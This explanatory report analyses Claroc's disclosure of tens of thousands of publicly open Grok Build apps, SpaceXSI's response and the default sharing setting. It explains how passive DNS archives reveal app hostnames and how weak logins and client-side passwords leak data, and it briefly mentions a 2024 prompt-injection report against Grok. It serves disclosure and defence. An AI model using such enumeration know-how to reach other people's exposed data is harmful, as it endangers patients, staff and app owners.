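# SpaceXSI's response to Claroc's November 2026 disclosure about Grok Build

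## What Claroc found in apps published with Grok Build

SpaceXSI makes Grok, an AI assistant like ChatGPT and Claude. The company was first called xAI and later SpaceXAI, and it belongs to the same group as the social network X. Grok has included an app builder, Grok Build, since the summer of 2026. A user describes software in the chat, and Grok writes it, runs it and, if the user wishes, publishes it on the web. This is a form of vibe coding, making software by describing it to an AI model, often without reading the code.

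On 10 November 2026 the security firm Claroc published a study of apps published with Grok Build. It had found 35,578 open apps, meaning apps that anyone with the address can load without signing in. Most were harmless. Some held patient data, staff lists or passwords, and employees of SpaceXSI and X had made 24 of them.

Claroc's study is titled *GhostShares 2*, according to Cornelißen's *Grok Build* (2026). The firm's earlier study, published in October, covered Muse, Meta's AI agent. It found more than 6,800 shared conversations by much the same method, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026).

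### Two products, one name

The app builder first appeared on 28 July 2026 as Build Mode, an early beta for subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, the company's top plan. The launch post, *Introducing Build Mode* (2026), still carries the company's older name, SpaceXAI. The company said a user could go from an idea to a working program inside the chat and then "publish it to a link anyone can open". On 19 August the company opened the feature to every plan, on the web and on phones. By then the feature was called Grok Build, as in the title of SpaceXAI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026).

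The name Grok Build already belonged to a coding agent for professional software engineers, which the company released when it was still called xAI. Engadget covered that launch in *xAI introduces its coding agent called Grok Build*. The agent is a command-line tool that runs in a terminal on a developer's own machine, where it edits the files of an existing project and runs commands. Appwrite's *Grok Build Mode*, a blog post from a company that sells backend services to app makers, compares the tool with the app builder because people easily confuse them. Each product has also had its own bad press. Reports about the command-line tool uploading code repositories date from 14 July, two weeks before the app builder existed, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026). Claroc's study covers only the app builder.

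In its July post, SpaceXSI suggested using Grok Build to make games and landing pages, but also "internal utilities" and business dashboards, for which Grok could pull in a company's own data through connectors and turn it into live charts. It invited users to share the result with their team. An employee who put a sales map into a Grok app that autumn was therefore using the product for roughly the purpose the company had advertised.

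### From prompt to public address

Publishing takes a few steps, and the exposure came about at the last of them.

The user types a description, and Grok writes the code and shows a working preview in the conversation. The user can change the layout or add features by sending more messages. The app stays private until the user clicks Publish, The Hacker News reports, and Claroc agrees with SpaceXSI that publishing is a deliberate act.

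Clicking Publish opens a screen where the creator chooses the app's address and access setting. Claroc saw three access options: "Only you", "Invited users" and "Anyone with the link". In the paid account the researchers used, "Anyone with the link" was already selected. Claroc and SpaceXSI disagree about this default.

The company's August post lists the choices a little differently, as "just you, anyone with the link, or the whole internet". This treats people with the link and the whole internet as different audiences, a distinction most people know from shared documents and photo albums. If only five colleagues have received a link, it works as a kind of password that keeps out strangers who have never seen it. The protection depends entirely on the link staying with those five, and any of them can forward it, but it is usually good enough for a lunch rota.

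On Grok, the link is mostly a hostname, the part of a web address that names the server. Every published app gets its own hostname under grok.me, and creators can also attach a domain they own. Grok suggests a name of four random words, and about half of the hostnames Claroc found followed that pattern. Creators presumably typed in the rest themselves.

Each app's name contains four random words. If Grok draws on a list of 2,000 words, there are 2,000⁴, or 16 trillion, possible names for about forty thousand apps. Someone trying names at random would need about 400 million attempts, on average, to find each app. Such a name therefore looks private and is nearly impossible to guess, but Claroc did not have to guess the names.

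### How a hostname ends up in an archive

When a colleague opens a link to example.grok.me/customers, the browser needs the server's numerical address to connect, so the computer sends a query for the address of example.grok.me to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. A server that handles these queries for many users returns the address. The browser then connects to the Grok server and requests the page at /customers.

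The computer needs only the hostname to find the server, so its DNS query leaks the hostname but not the path, which is the part after the hostname. The computer sends the path later, in the request to the server itself.

Some operators of DNS servers pass on a record of the names they have resolved, and passive DNS services collect these records in searchable archives. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Meta Muse*, in his article on the earlier Claroc study, that the archives exist for analysing attacks and phishing. For example, an investigator who has found one fraudulent site can search for other names its owner has used. The archives are a standard security tool, and anyone with an account can search them. But they can list an intensive-care unit's briefing page as well as a phishing site. Once somebody has opened an app, its hostname may be in the archive, even if few people received the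 link.

The four random words give little protection because they are in the hostname, which DNS lookups can expose. Claroc had already written about Muse that "a hostname is not a secret". The words would have been safer in the path, which DNS lookups do not include, but *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people can still forward a full link and search engines can still index it.

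Muse's design was worse in one respect, because its hostnames included the title of the shared conversation and anyone could tell from the archive alone what people had been discussing. Grok hostnames consist of four random words, so Claroc had to load an app to learn what it contained.

The passive DNS archive does not give anyone access to an app. An app set to "Only you" can also have its hostname in the archive, but a stranger who opens the address is asked to sign in. The 35,578 apps were exposed because their hostnames could be found and their access setting let anyone in. Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, called the cause a "flaw" in Grok Build. If so, it is a design flaw, since the servers applied the setting correctly and Claroc opened the apps without bypassing any protection.

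### The counts

Popular AI reports that Claroc identified 43,601 hostnames under grok.me and tried 43,551 of them. Of those, 37,571 led to an app that was still live. The researchers loaded each app's first page once, without signing in. The page opened for 35,578 apps, and for the other 1,993 the server returned HTTP 401, the standard code for a page that requires authentication.

The 35,578 open apps made up 94.7% of the live apps. The summary line of *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), a report from the large Chinese news site 凤凰网, wrongly applies that percentage to all 43,551 addresses tried. The open apps were 81.7% of that total, because nearly six thousand of the addresses no longer led anywhere. Le Monde Informatique's *Grok Build* (2026) correctly compares the 35,578 with the number of live apps.

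Even on the right base, the 94.7% figure covers only apps that Claroc's search could find. Nobody outside SpaceXSI knows how many projects people have made with Grok, and unpublished projects have no public address, so the search could not find them. Among published apps, the archives favour those that people visited. A link shared around an office of two hundred had many more chances to leave a record than one that only its creator opened, and a widely shared app is also more likely to have a permissive setting. The share of all published apps that are open could therefore be much lower than 94.7%, though there is no way to say by how much. The count of 35,578 open apps still holds as a minimum, because any open apps the archives missed would add to it.

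An app counted as open if Grok's own access control did not stop a visitor before the first page loaded. The figure of 35,578 is therefore a count of apps whose first page loaded, not of apps whose databases a stranger could read. Some apps also have their own sign-in buttons, which Grok writes into the app's code. Such an app, if set to "Anyone with the link", would seem to count as open even if a stranger could get no further than the buttons. Claroc's tests suggest that these buttons offer little protection. In one app that the firm built for the purpose, the team login admitted people who did not belong to the team.

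### The estimates

Claroc got its counts by recording how each server responded. Deciding what an app contains takes judgment, and there were 35,578 apps to check, so Claroc combined automated screening with manual review. It found that about one open app in ten had internal or sensitive content, which would be about 3,600 apps. Between 650 and 800 held private data, and about 2% contained material that Claroc rated high or critical in severity.

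Cornelißen reports that the range of 650 to 800 was extrapolated from a sample. His article does not give the sample size, so it is hard to know how reliable the range is. If Claroc had drawn apps at random and quoted the usual 95% margin of error, it would have needed to examine more than eleven thousand of them to get a range this narrow. More probably, software picked out candidates and people then checked some of those. In that case, the error depends on how often the software missed apps it should have flagged, which a margin of sampling error would not capture.

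The 2% and the 650 to 800 may also describe largely the same apps, since 2% of 35,578 is about 710. Adding the two figures together would be a mistake because it could count the same apps twice.

Claroc assigned the severity ratings itself, and another firm could draw the line between "internal" and "harmless" differently and get one in fifteen, or one in seven. The estimates may be too low, because the researchers loaded only the first page of each app and may have missed data on later pages. They may also be too high, because people fill prototypes with invented customers and patients, and an outsider cannot always tell these from real ones. The estimates are good enough to show that the serious cases numbered in the hundreds, among a much larger number of games, calculators and landing pages, but they don't support a much more precise figure.

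### What the open apps contained

The 24 staff apps, made by employees of SpaceXSI and X, are the best-documented group. They included a confidential onboarding plan for a new sales hire, which listed the addresses of internal systems, and a sales territory map covering 594 accounts. Others were campaign reports and advertising proposals, including one from X to a US federal agency that was marked "confidential". These are routine sales documents, and exposing them would not threaten a company's survival. But the account map would be useful to a competitor, and the system addresses would save an intruder some work, even though they don't give access by themselves. The staff apps matter more for what they suggest about other users. If employees of Grok Build's maker and its sister company could leave confidential material exposed, someone new to the tool, such as a hospital administrator,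 had little chance of avoiding the same mistake.

Besides the staff apps, Claroc found internal data from 30 other organisations it could identify. Twenty-six of them have more than 1,000 employees, and six are in the Fortune 500. They work in fields including construction, energy, healthcare and defence. Claroc has not published their names, so outsiders cannot check this part of the study.

Claroc found a hospital group's searchable staff list covering more than 3,500 employees, an intensive-care briefing on a single patient that included laboratory values, and a fire department's live shift board. 凤凰网 also mentions job applicants' names and email addresses, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) adds the medical exams and contractor data named in its headline.

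Claroc also found a contractor's timesheet app whose script contained the passwords for its 18 user accounts in plain text. This is an old mistake in web programming. The script runs in the visitor's browser, so the server has to send it to every visitor before they log in. If the script contains the correct passwords, perhaps because it compares them with what the user types, everyone who opens the page receives them, even if there is a login screen. An experienced programmer would probably have noticed this on reading the code, but Grok Build's selling point is that nobody has to read the code. Because people reuse passwords, anyone who has the list may also be able to get into the users' accounts on other services.

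Claroc identified thirty organisations among the publishers of the 650 to 800 apps with private data. Unless those organisations made more than ten such apps each, on average, most of the apps came from individuals or from organisations that Claroc could not identify. An outside researcher has nobody obvious to contact about those apps, but SpaceXSI has their publishers' accounts.

### How far to trust the findings

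Claroc sells security services for AI-built apps, so it benefits from large, alarming figures. Cornelißen points out that the study ends with an advertisement for those services, but he also notes that Claroc describes its method openly. This openness adds a good deal of credibility, though more to the counts than to the estimates. Anyone with access to the same archives could have repeated the counts that week and found any errors. The estimates depend on Claroc's own judgment of what is sensitive and how severe it is, so any commercial bias would be more likely to affect them. SpaceXSI took all 24 staff apps offline, which it would hardly have done if they did not exist.

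The researchers say they did not sign in to other people's apps, change any data there or use any credentials they found. They altered records only in two test apps of their own, which they had filled with made-up data. One was a contact list for which Grok had set up a database but no sign-in. According to The Hacker News, the researchers could add an entry without an account, and it then appeared for the next person who opened the app. So a stranger can write to some Grok apps as well as read them. It is unknown how many of the 35,578 apps allow this, because checking would have meant tampering with them. It is also unknown whether the 18 passwords still worked, because the researchers did not try them.

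The largest gap in the findings is that Claroc could not tell from outside whether anyone else had found these apps and copied what was in them. Claroc found them with a commercial archive and a browser, and others could have done the same at any time in the fifteen weeks between the launch and the study. Any evidence of this would be in the hosting servers' access logs, which SpaceXSI holds.

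## Receiving the report, 8 to 10 November 2026

Claroc first wrote to SpaceXSI on Sunday 8 November. Cornelißen reports that Claroc used the address in SpaceXSI's security.txt file and wrote there again on Monday 9 November. The Monday report added 22 staff apps, according to Popular AI, so the first had presumably named two of the eventual 24. Claroc published its study on Tuesday 10 November and says it had received no reply by then, although SpaceXSI had given a journalist a statement about how publishing works in Grok.

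At some point a Claroc manager also tagged Elon Musk, whose companies include SpaceXSI and X, in a post on X. Claroc says SpaceXSI took down the staff apps only after this post.

The coverage gives dates but no times of day, so SpaceXSI could have had between just over 24 hours and just under 72 from the first message to the study. That period included one full working day, Monday.

Most of this timeline comes from Claroc alone. The study and the post on X were public, and the journalist can confirm the statement, but the two messages were private, and outsiders can't check whether they went unanswered. Claroc might not have counted an automatic receipt, which many security addresses send, as a reply. The dates are probably right, since SpaceXSI could refute false ones from its mail records and Claroc, as a security firm, would risk its reputation by giving them.

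The content of the messages is less clear. Popular AI mentions only staff apps in the Monday report. If Claroc had also written about the hospital and the fire department, or about the tens of thousands of other open apps, SpaceXSI knew about them and dealt only with its own material. If the messages were mainly about staff apps, removing those apps was a natural response, and the company learned about the rest from the study, like everyone else.

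### The post on X

Januschewsky (2026), in *Grok-Apps offen*, identifies the second person tagged in the post as Matt Palmer, a manager on Grok. 24 Канал's *Grok випадково відкрив доступ до внутрішніх даних SpaceXSI та тисяч користувачів* (2026), which relays Engadget's reporting, mentions Musk and an unnamed company representative. Palmer's name therefore comes from a single blog. Its author openly dislikes Musk and Grok, which is a reason for caution about the blog's judgments but hardly about a detail like this one.

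Neither article quotes the post or gives its time. Januschewsky places it after the unanswered report and before SpaceXSI's comments to journalists, and Cornelißen says the company commented to a journalist before the study appeared. If both are right and are referring to the same comments, the post went up between 8 and 10 November. Depending on its wording, it may have been the first public disclosure of the problem, in which case SpaceXSI had less than two days' private notice.

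SpaceXSI acted after the post, but this is limited evidence that it acted because of the post. Its security team could have opened Claroc's message on Monday morning, checked the apps and removed them a day later without ever seeing the post. However, SpaceXSI answered the press before it answered the researchers, which suggests that the news reached senior people by some route other than the security address. That route could have been the post, which tagged Musk, or a journalist's email. Claroc's version is plausible, but only SpaceXSI's internal records could confirm it.

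### The address in security.txt

A security.txt file tells outsiders where to report security problems to an organisation. The organisation places it on its website at the fixed path /.well-known/security.txt. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published the format in 2022 as RFC 9116. The file must contain a contact, such as an email address or a web form, and an expiry date, which lets a reader spot an out-of-date file. Other entries, such as a link to the organisation's disclosure policy or a key for encrypting messages, are optional.

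Without such a file, a researcher has to guess at an address, try customer support or look for an employee on social media, and the report can easily get lost. Publishing the file does not commit a company to reply within a certain time, or at all, unless its policy says so. Still, Claroc used the channel that SpaceXSI had set up, so the company had little basis for saying that the report went to the wrong place.

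Claroc's report may have been hard to route even at the right address. The newsletter *EPIC FAILS in Application Development Security practice processes, training, implementation*, from rgrupeappsecnewsbits, summarises what the US cybersecurity agency CISA learned from a leak of its own data. CISA's reporting channels were poorly defined, and the researcher who reported the leak had to try several. One lesson was that an organisation needs separate channels for incidents that affect the organisation itself and for problems with its products or customers.

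Claroc's findings belonged in both channels. They included confidential sales documents from SpaceXSI and X, customers' apps full of personal data, and an objection to the default in the publishing screen. The default is not a bug in the ordinary sense, so an employee who sorts reports by looking for faulty code might well have misclassified this one. That could explain a slow answer about the default, but not about a patient's laboratory values, which any reader would have recognised as urgent.

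### What coordinated disclosure asks of each side

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing it. Two international standards set out the company's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing information about flaws, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers handling flaws internally. The company should acknowledge the report, assess whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, fix it, and keep the researcher informed throughout. The researcher should supply enough detail for the company to reproduce the problem, take no more data than they need to prove the flaw exists, and give the company a reasonable time before publishing. It is also good practice to tell the company the planned publication date, though it is unclear whether Claroc did.

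These are professional norms, and "reasonable" has no single agreed meaning. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has mediated between researchers and companies since the 1980s, normally publishes 45 days after the first report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for a fix, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

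Acknowledging a report takes much less work than fixing the flaw, so the usual time is shorter. CISA's model policy for US federal agencies promises an acknowledgement within three business days. Even by that fairly strict standard, SpaceXSI, which is not a federal agency, had until the end of Wednesday 11 November to acknowledge Sunday's message. Claroc published on Tuesday 10 November, so the lack of a reply by then is weak evidence that SpaceXSI neglects security reports.

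The statement to the journalist is harder to excuse. SpaceXSI had time to defend its product to the press, so it could also have sent the researchers two lines saying that it had received their report and was looking into it.

### Was two days long enough?

Two days is far less than companies usually get to fix a flaw, and less than Claroc had given Meta a month earlier. According to AiSeek's *Meta pauses Muse chat sharing; all 40 pages checked return errors* (2026), Claroc reported the flaw in Muse on 8 October through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. David Singleton wrote on Meta's behalf in a 22 October post, which Popular AI reproduces, that a researcher had published the details "earlier this week", so Meta had at least ten days. Claroc may have had a good reason to give SpaceXSI less time, but it also had a commercial interest in following up quickly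 on a study that had drawn attention.

The usual disclosure periods suit flaws that need a patch, though. When a researcher finds a hole in an operating system, the maker has to write and test a patch, and millions of people then have to install it. Until they do, secrecy protects them, because attackers may not know about the hole and users cannot close it themselves. Owners of open Grok apps didn't need a patch. They could close an app in a minute by changing its access setting, but they first had to know that it was open to strangers, and secrecy kept that information from them as well as from attackers.

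Secrecy was also less useful than usual because Claroc had described the method in October. Anyone who had read about Muse could try the same search on another company's domain. A thief could still learn from the November study that a search under grok.me would turn up hospital data and working apps with passwords in them. SpaceXSI had not closed the other users' apps when the study appeared, so a reader could look for them. Withholding the organisations' names protected them from readers who wanted one particular victim, but it did little against someone willing to load thousands of pages, as Claroc had done.

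The best evidence for acting quickly is 24 Канал's report that some organisations restricted access soon after hearing from Claroc. But Claroc could have told them without publishing anything. According to Cornelißen, it has been writing to the affected organisations since 10 November, the day the study came out, so the thirty it had identified got little or no head start on strangers who read the study.

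Claroc could have written to those thirty owners on the Sunday, when it wrote to SpaceXSI, and published a week later. Most of them would have had a chance to close their apps before publication. But owners whom Claroc could not identify would have been exposed for another week, and some of their apps had already been open for months. Publication helped those owners only if they happened to read about it or if it pushed SpaceXSI to act for them. A week's delay looks like the better choice, and the case against Claroc is more about the order in which it told people than about the two days.

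The argument for urgency would be stronger if Claroc had seen signs that others were already collecting the data. Project Zero's seven-day limit is meant for that situation, in which even a day or two can be too long. Without such signs, the argument is based on the possibility of copying rather than a known case.

### Earlier reports to xAI

SpaceXSI's record under the name xAI gives some reason to doubt that it would have used a longer period well, though the two cases here are old and differ from Claroc's.

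In 2024 a researcher privately reported ways to manipulate Grok through prompt injection, or hiding instructions for an AI model in the material it reads. According to the researcher's account, which Willison quotes in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, the company asked questions over several weeks and then closed every report as "Informational", a label for findings that a company does not intend to treat as flaws. The company read and replied to the reports but disagreed with the researcher about whether it had anything to fix. It could easily respond to a complaint about a default in the same way.

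The 2025 case involved an API key, a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to identify its account. Anyone who has the key can use the service as that account. An xAI employee had left the key in a public code repository on GitHub, and GitGuardian, a company that scans such repositories for leaked credentials, found it. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained language models, including unreleased versions of Grok and one whose name suggests it was for SpaceX.

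GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian alerted xAI's security team directly. The team told it to report the matter through the company's bug bounty programme on HackerOne. This was a poor response, because the team already knew which key to cancel and could have done so in minutes. The repository nevertheless disappeared from GitHub a few hours later.

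So a private warning had no effect for 59 days. This partly justifies Claroc's impatience, but the warning had gone to one employee, who may have missed it or not understood it, and the security team seems to have acted on the day it heard. Claroc wrote to the company's published security address from the start, but went public on the second day, before it could find out whether writing there would have worked.

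## Closing access to the exposed apps

SpaceXSI took all 24 staff apps offline within four days of Claroc's first message. According to Claroc, SpaceXSI did not do the same for anyone else's apps.

### The 24 staff apps

Nobody has published when the apps were removed. Claroc reported 22 of them on Monday 9 November, so they were presumably still open that day. 凤凰网's *马斯克自家AI暴露自家机密？* (2026) reported that all 24 were gone at 10:00 Beijing time on Thursday 12 November, which was still Wednesday evening in California. SpaceXSI therefore took at most three days to remove those 22, which is a respectable pace, though it had not yet answered the researchers.

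SpaceXSI removed the same number of apps that Claroc reported, which suggests that it worked from Claroc's list. Claroc could find only apps whose hostnames were in the archive, and presumably had to recognise staff apps by their content. SpaceXSI knows which accounts belong to its employees, so it could have listed every app they had published. It may have done this and closed a few more apps without saying so. If it didn't, other staff apps may still be open.

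Closing these apps was also an easy decision. The material belonged to SpaceXSI and X, so the company was not overriding a customer's choice. The closure might have inconvenienced mainly X's advertisers. Januschewsky counts eight advertising proposals among the 24, and proposals are meant for readers outside the company. An employee may have chosen "Anyone with the link" so that a client could open the proposal without an account. "Invited users" would have been the right setting for sharing it, though the client would have had to take one more step.

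The 24 staff apps were about 0.07% of the 35,578 open apps. That comparison is a little unfair to SpaceXSI, because most of the others were games and calculators that nobody needed to close. Claroc estimates that 650 to 800 of the apps held private data. If all 24 staff apps were among them, SpaceXSI removed 3 to 4% of that group. The share may be lower, since a staff app such as a sales plan can be confidential without containing anything private about a person.

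### Everyone else's apps

Several outlets found no sign of wider action. 凤凰网 wrote that the handling of other users' apps had not been announced, and Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026) found no confirmation of a general change to the publishing settings. As of 12 November, Popular AI could not confirm that anyone had secured the other exposed apps. These reports all rely largely on Claroc's study and SpaceXSI's comments to journalists, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

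A few organisations restricted access after hearing from Claroc, so some of the remaining apps have certainly closed since the study. A repeat scan would show how many. In Claroc's original count, 5.3% of the live apps required a sign-in. If SpaceXSI had closed access across the platform, nearly all of them would now require one or return an error. If only the thirty organisations that Claroc identified had acted, and each had closed ten apps, the figure would rise to just 6.1%.

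SpaceXSI could have found out which apps were urgent by asking Claroc for the addresses or searching its own servers, so it could not plausibly claim not to know. Few Grok apps are likely to contain a roster of 3,500 hospital employees.

### Why a new link does not close an app

Changing an exposed app's address doesn't protect it if the server still responds at the old one, because passive DNS archives keep old hostnames and the owner cannot remove them. The new address can also enter the archives as soon as a colleague opens it.

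Deleting the old hostname from the DNS is better, but people who know the hostname may still be able to reach the app. Hosting platforms usually run many sites on the same servers, and the browser includes the site's hostname in its request. Someone can therefore send a request for the old hostname to a server that hosts other Grok apps, without looking the name up. If that server still has the app under the old name, it will send the page.

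A login screen inside a Grok Build app is only as secure as the code behind it, which Grok writes. Claroc asked Grok Build for a customer list with a team login for a sales team of four. Cornelißen explains that the login added anyone with a Google account to the team before checking whether they were a member, so everyone passed the check. An account that nobody had invited could read, edit and delete the customer records.

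In this test, the app correctly authenticated its visitors, since Google confirmed who they were, but it then authorized all of them to use it.

The reliable way to close an app is to have the server check every request, for data as well as for the page, before it sends anything. In many web apps, the page loads first and a script in it then requests the records separately. If the server checks only requests for the page, a stranger who works out where the script gets the records can get them directly.

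Claroc tested Grok's own access setting and found that "Only you" blocked strangers from both the page and its data. SpaceXSI could therefore protect the hospital and the fire department without first writing a patch, by changing the setting on their apps or getting the owners to change it.

Unpublishing suits an app that nobody uses any more, as long as the server also stops sending the data. For any app with internal information, Popular AI recommends opening it in a private browser window while signed out to see whether the page or its data still loads. The test takes a minute and doesn't require the owner to understand the code.

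Closing an app does not delete copies that visitors have already made. The contractor's timesheet app sent 18 passwords to every visitor, and anyone who saved the app's script still has them, so the contractor has to replace the passwords as well as close the app.

### How Meta closed Muse

A month earlier, Meta had faced much the same problem with at least 6,800 discoverable Muse conversations and had suspended sharing for everyone. Claroc then rechecked 40 of the pages, and all returned errors.

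Forty pages is a small sample, but it is fairly convincing. If Claroc picked them at random, then with 95% confidence, at most about 7% of all the pages were still open, which could be nearly 500 conversations. But Meta had switched off a feature that all the pages depended on, so if these 40 had closed, the rest probably had too.

Meta's speed is less impressive than it first appears. In his 22 October post, Meta's David Singleton wrote that the company had disabled sharing "immediately", but he seems to be counting from the publication of the details that week. Claroc had made its private report on 8 October, at least ten days earlier. If Meta left sharing on throughout that time, it too waited until the matter was public, and it waited longer than SpaceXSI did over the staff apps. Meta did better than SpaceXSI in closing everything.

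It was also easier for Meta to do. A shared chat is usually a record of something finished, which the owner wants to show to a few people. If the link stops working, the owner can email them the text. Singleton's term, "shared artifacts", may cover more than conversations, but few people were probably running a business from one.

A Grok app can be in daily use, and many are meant for the public. The August post from SpaceXAI showed published apps at live grok.me addresses as examples of what users could make. One was a driving game set in an endless forest. A game like that is meant to be open to strangers, as is a shop's landing page. If SpaceXSI had copied Meta's response, it would have broken many apps that were working as their owners wanted.

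### The shared chats of 2025

Both companies had earlier cases to learn from. In the summer of 2025, people found shared ChatGPT conversations through Google. OpenAI had let users tick a box to make a shared chat discoverable, and some had evidently ticked it without understanding what it meant. Within days of the press reports, OpenAI removed the option and began working to get the chats out of search results.

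Grok's case followed in August 2025 and was much larger. Januschewsky recalls Forbes reporting that people could find more than 370,000 shared Grok conversations through Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. The conversations included medical questions and at least one password. Grok's share button had made them searchable without a warning or a checkbox. The company, then still xAI, did not answer Forbes' request for comment.

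Exposure through search engines is easier to fix than exposure through passive DNS. A site can mark a page as not for indexing, and the large search engines respect the mark and accept requests to remove old results. OpenAI could therefore hide the chats from most strangers while keeping the links working. Passive DNS archives record lookups and never visit the page, so marking the page has no effect on them. SpaceXSI could not do the same for the apps on grok.me and had to choose which ones to close.

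### The options open to SpaceXSI

Suspending public sharing, as Meta did, would have protected every exposed owner at once. But by Claroc's estimates, it would also have cut off public access to between 43 and 54 other apps for each one with private data. The ratio seems no better elsewhere. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the Israeli security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or one in 76, contained sensitive corporate data, although Red Access and Claroc were not counting quite the same things.

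A suspension would have done little harm to most of the harmless apps. Having a calculator offline for three days is a nuisance. A landing page that returns an error in the week of a product launch could cost its owner money, and some owners would switch permanently to a competitor. But nobody can make a patient's laboratory values private again once a stranger has copied them. Suspending the apps for a day or two while SpaceXSI sorted them would have been defensible, though an open-ended suspension would have been hard to justify for a product whose purpose is to publish apps.

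SpaceXSI could also have paused only new public apps. That would have kept the existing games and landing pages accessible, but it would also have left the existing hospital apps exposed, and those were the urgent problem.

Removing only the apps known to be sensitive does the least damage. SpaceXSI could have started with Claroc's confirmed cases on the day it received them, and no game would have gone offline. But Claroc had confirmed only some of the cases and estimated the rest, so SpaceXSI would have had to screen the apps itself to find the others.

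Suppose that 700 of the open apps held private data, and that SpaceXSI's screening caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. These error rates are invented, but plausible for software that reads text. The screening would flag 630 apps correctly and about 1,740 by mistake, and would miss 70. Nearly three quarters of the flagged apps would be harmless, but 95% of harmless apps would stay online. Ten people spending two minutes on each flagged app could review them all in a working day and reopen the harmless ones.

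Screening would require SpaceXSI to read its customers' apps, some of which contain medical records. Customers could reasonably object; a hospital, for example, might not want a SpaceXSI employee looking through its staff list. But the pages were already open to anyone. Software could do most of the reading, and app owners, rather than reviewers, could settle doubtful cases.

Requiring sign-in for every app until its owner confirmed their choice would have covered the apps that screening missed. But if any Grok account were enough, a stranger could have created one and opened the app, just as an uninvited Google account gave access to Claroc's test app. The rule would have slowed automated collection and left a record of who had looked, but it would not have kept anyone out. To protect the data, SpaceXSI would have had to switch each app to "Only you" or "Invited users" and ask the owner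 whether it should be public.

Under this rule, an attentive owner of a game would have to click once, and the game might be offline for a few hours. A game that people still play could stay closed for months if its maker has lost interest and doesn't read their email. But the rule would also close forgotten apps that contain customer lists. These apps are among the most dangerous because nobody is watching them.

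On the evidence available by 12 November, SpaceXSI in effect left owners to decide whether to close access to their apps. This approach breaks nothing and respects the people who chose "Anyone with the link" deliberately. It also fits the company's position that publishing takes several steps and that creators decide. But it relies on owners knowing that strangers can find their apps, and a hospital administrator who thought the link was private has no reason to check.

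The best response would probably have combined screening with confirmation. SpaceXSI could have closed access to the apps in Claroc's confirmed cases at once, screened the rest within a day or two, and switched the flagged apps to "Only you" with a message to their owners. It could then have given the other owners a week or two to confirm that their apps should be public, while the games and landing pages stayed online. A few apps with private data would have stayed open until the deadline, but far fewer than the several hundred that SpaceXSI left open.

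Even the urgent cases needed care. The fire department's shift board was live, and crews may have relied on it to see who was on duty. Setting it to "Only you" would have shut out the firefighters as well as strangers. For an app like that, SpaceXSI would have done better to phone the owner, help them set up "Invited users", and close public access during the same call.

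## Changing the default sharing setting

Closing the open apps would not have protected the data of someone who published a new one later. Claroc had found that the publishing screen had "Anyone with the link" already selected. SpaceXSI defended its publishing process in a statement to the press.

### SpaceXSI's statement and Claroc's reply

SpaceXSI said that Grok apps stay private until their creator shares them, that publishing takes several steps, and that the sharing setting on its employees' accounts defaults to "Only you". Employees have to change that setting to make an app public, according to henry (2026) in *马斯克Grok泄露自家机密！SpaceX特斯拉工资绩效全曝光，患者隐私也没逃过*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Radar Digital reports that the company disputed that Grok had published the apps automatically.

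Popular AI cites The Next Web for the statement. Cornelißen says only that a journalist had received one before the study came out, so The Next Web may have been the first outlet to get it.

Claroc accepts that creators publish deliberately. Its reply was that the extra clicks protect nothing if the last screen already has public access selected.

Both accounts can be true, because SpaceXSI was describing an app before its creator clicks Publish and Claroc was describing the screen that follows. A sales manager can deliberately ask for a customer list, check the preview, click Publish, accept the suggested address and confirm, without ever deciding who may open the app.

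Publishing an app in Grok puts it on a server at its own address. The creator chooses separately who can open it, and the publishing screen includes "Only you" as an option. Clicking Publish therefore doesn't show that the creator decided to make the app public, though SpaceXSI could argue that it does because publishing normally means making something public.

The hostnames suggest that even creators who stopped to edit an app's address rarely restricted access to it. Creators had presumably typed about half of the names themselves, on the same screen as the access setting. If the live apps were split the same way, about 18,800 of them had typed names. Only 1,993 live apps required a sign-in, so even if all of those had typed names, nearly nine in ten apps with typed names were open. Many of their creators surely wanted them open, because people pick memorable names for games and landing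 pages.

Claroc's evidence about the default comes from two test apps in one paid account, so free and business accounts may start with a different option. If they do, SpaceXSI could have said so, but its reported comments don't dispute what Claroc saw.

### The employee default and the 24 staff apps

SpaceXSI says it gives its employees a safer default than the one Claroc got as a paying customer. This may be because employees mostly build tools for work while customers build a lot of games, though customers build tools for work too. henry describes a scorecard from a Tesla service centre that listed 22 technicians with their productivity and bonuses. Whoever published it needed a private default as much as any salesperson at X did.

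The employee default also makes the 24 open staff apps harder to explain. Januschewsky sees two possibilities, though there are several others: either employees knowingly made their sales data public, or the default was not what the company says it was.

Employees may have changed the setting on purpose but misunderstood it. Someone sending an advertising proposal to a client could have picked "Anyone with the link", thinking only the client would have the link. This explanation is less likely for the onboarding plan, though a manager might have wanted a new hire to read it before they had a work account.

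Some of the apps may be older than the sharing setting. Basenor's *Grok Adds App Sharing and Access Controls for Builders* (2026), a post on a shop's blog, relays a 20 August announcement from Grok's account on X that users could now choose between private, team and public access. It describes the earlier controls as limited, and the July launch post had promised a link that anyone could open. An employee who published an app in the first three weeks may have had no private option, and a default introduced later would not necessarily have made the app private.

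The default for employees could also be newer than that. SpaceXSI described how staff accounts are set now, and the reports don't include the setting's start date. If the company introduced the default in October, or even after Claroc's first message, its statement would be accurate and the timing would explain the 24 apps.

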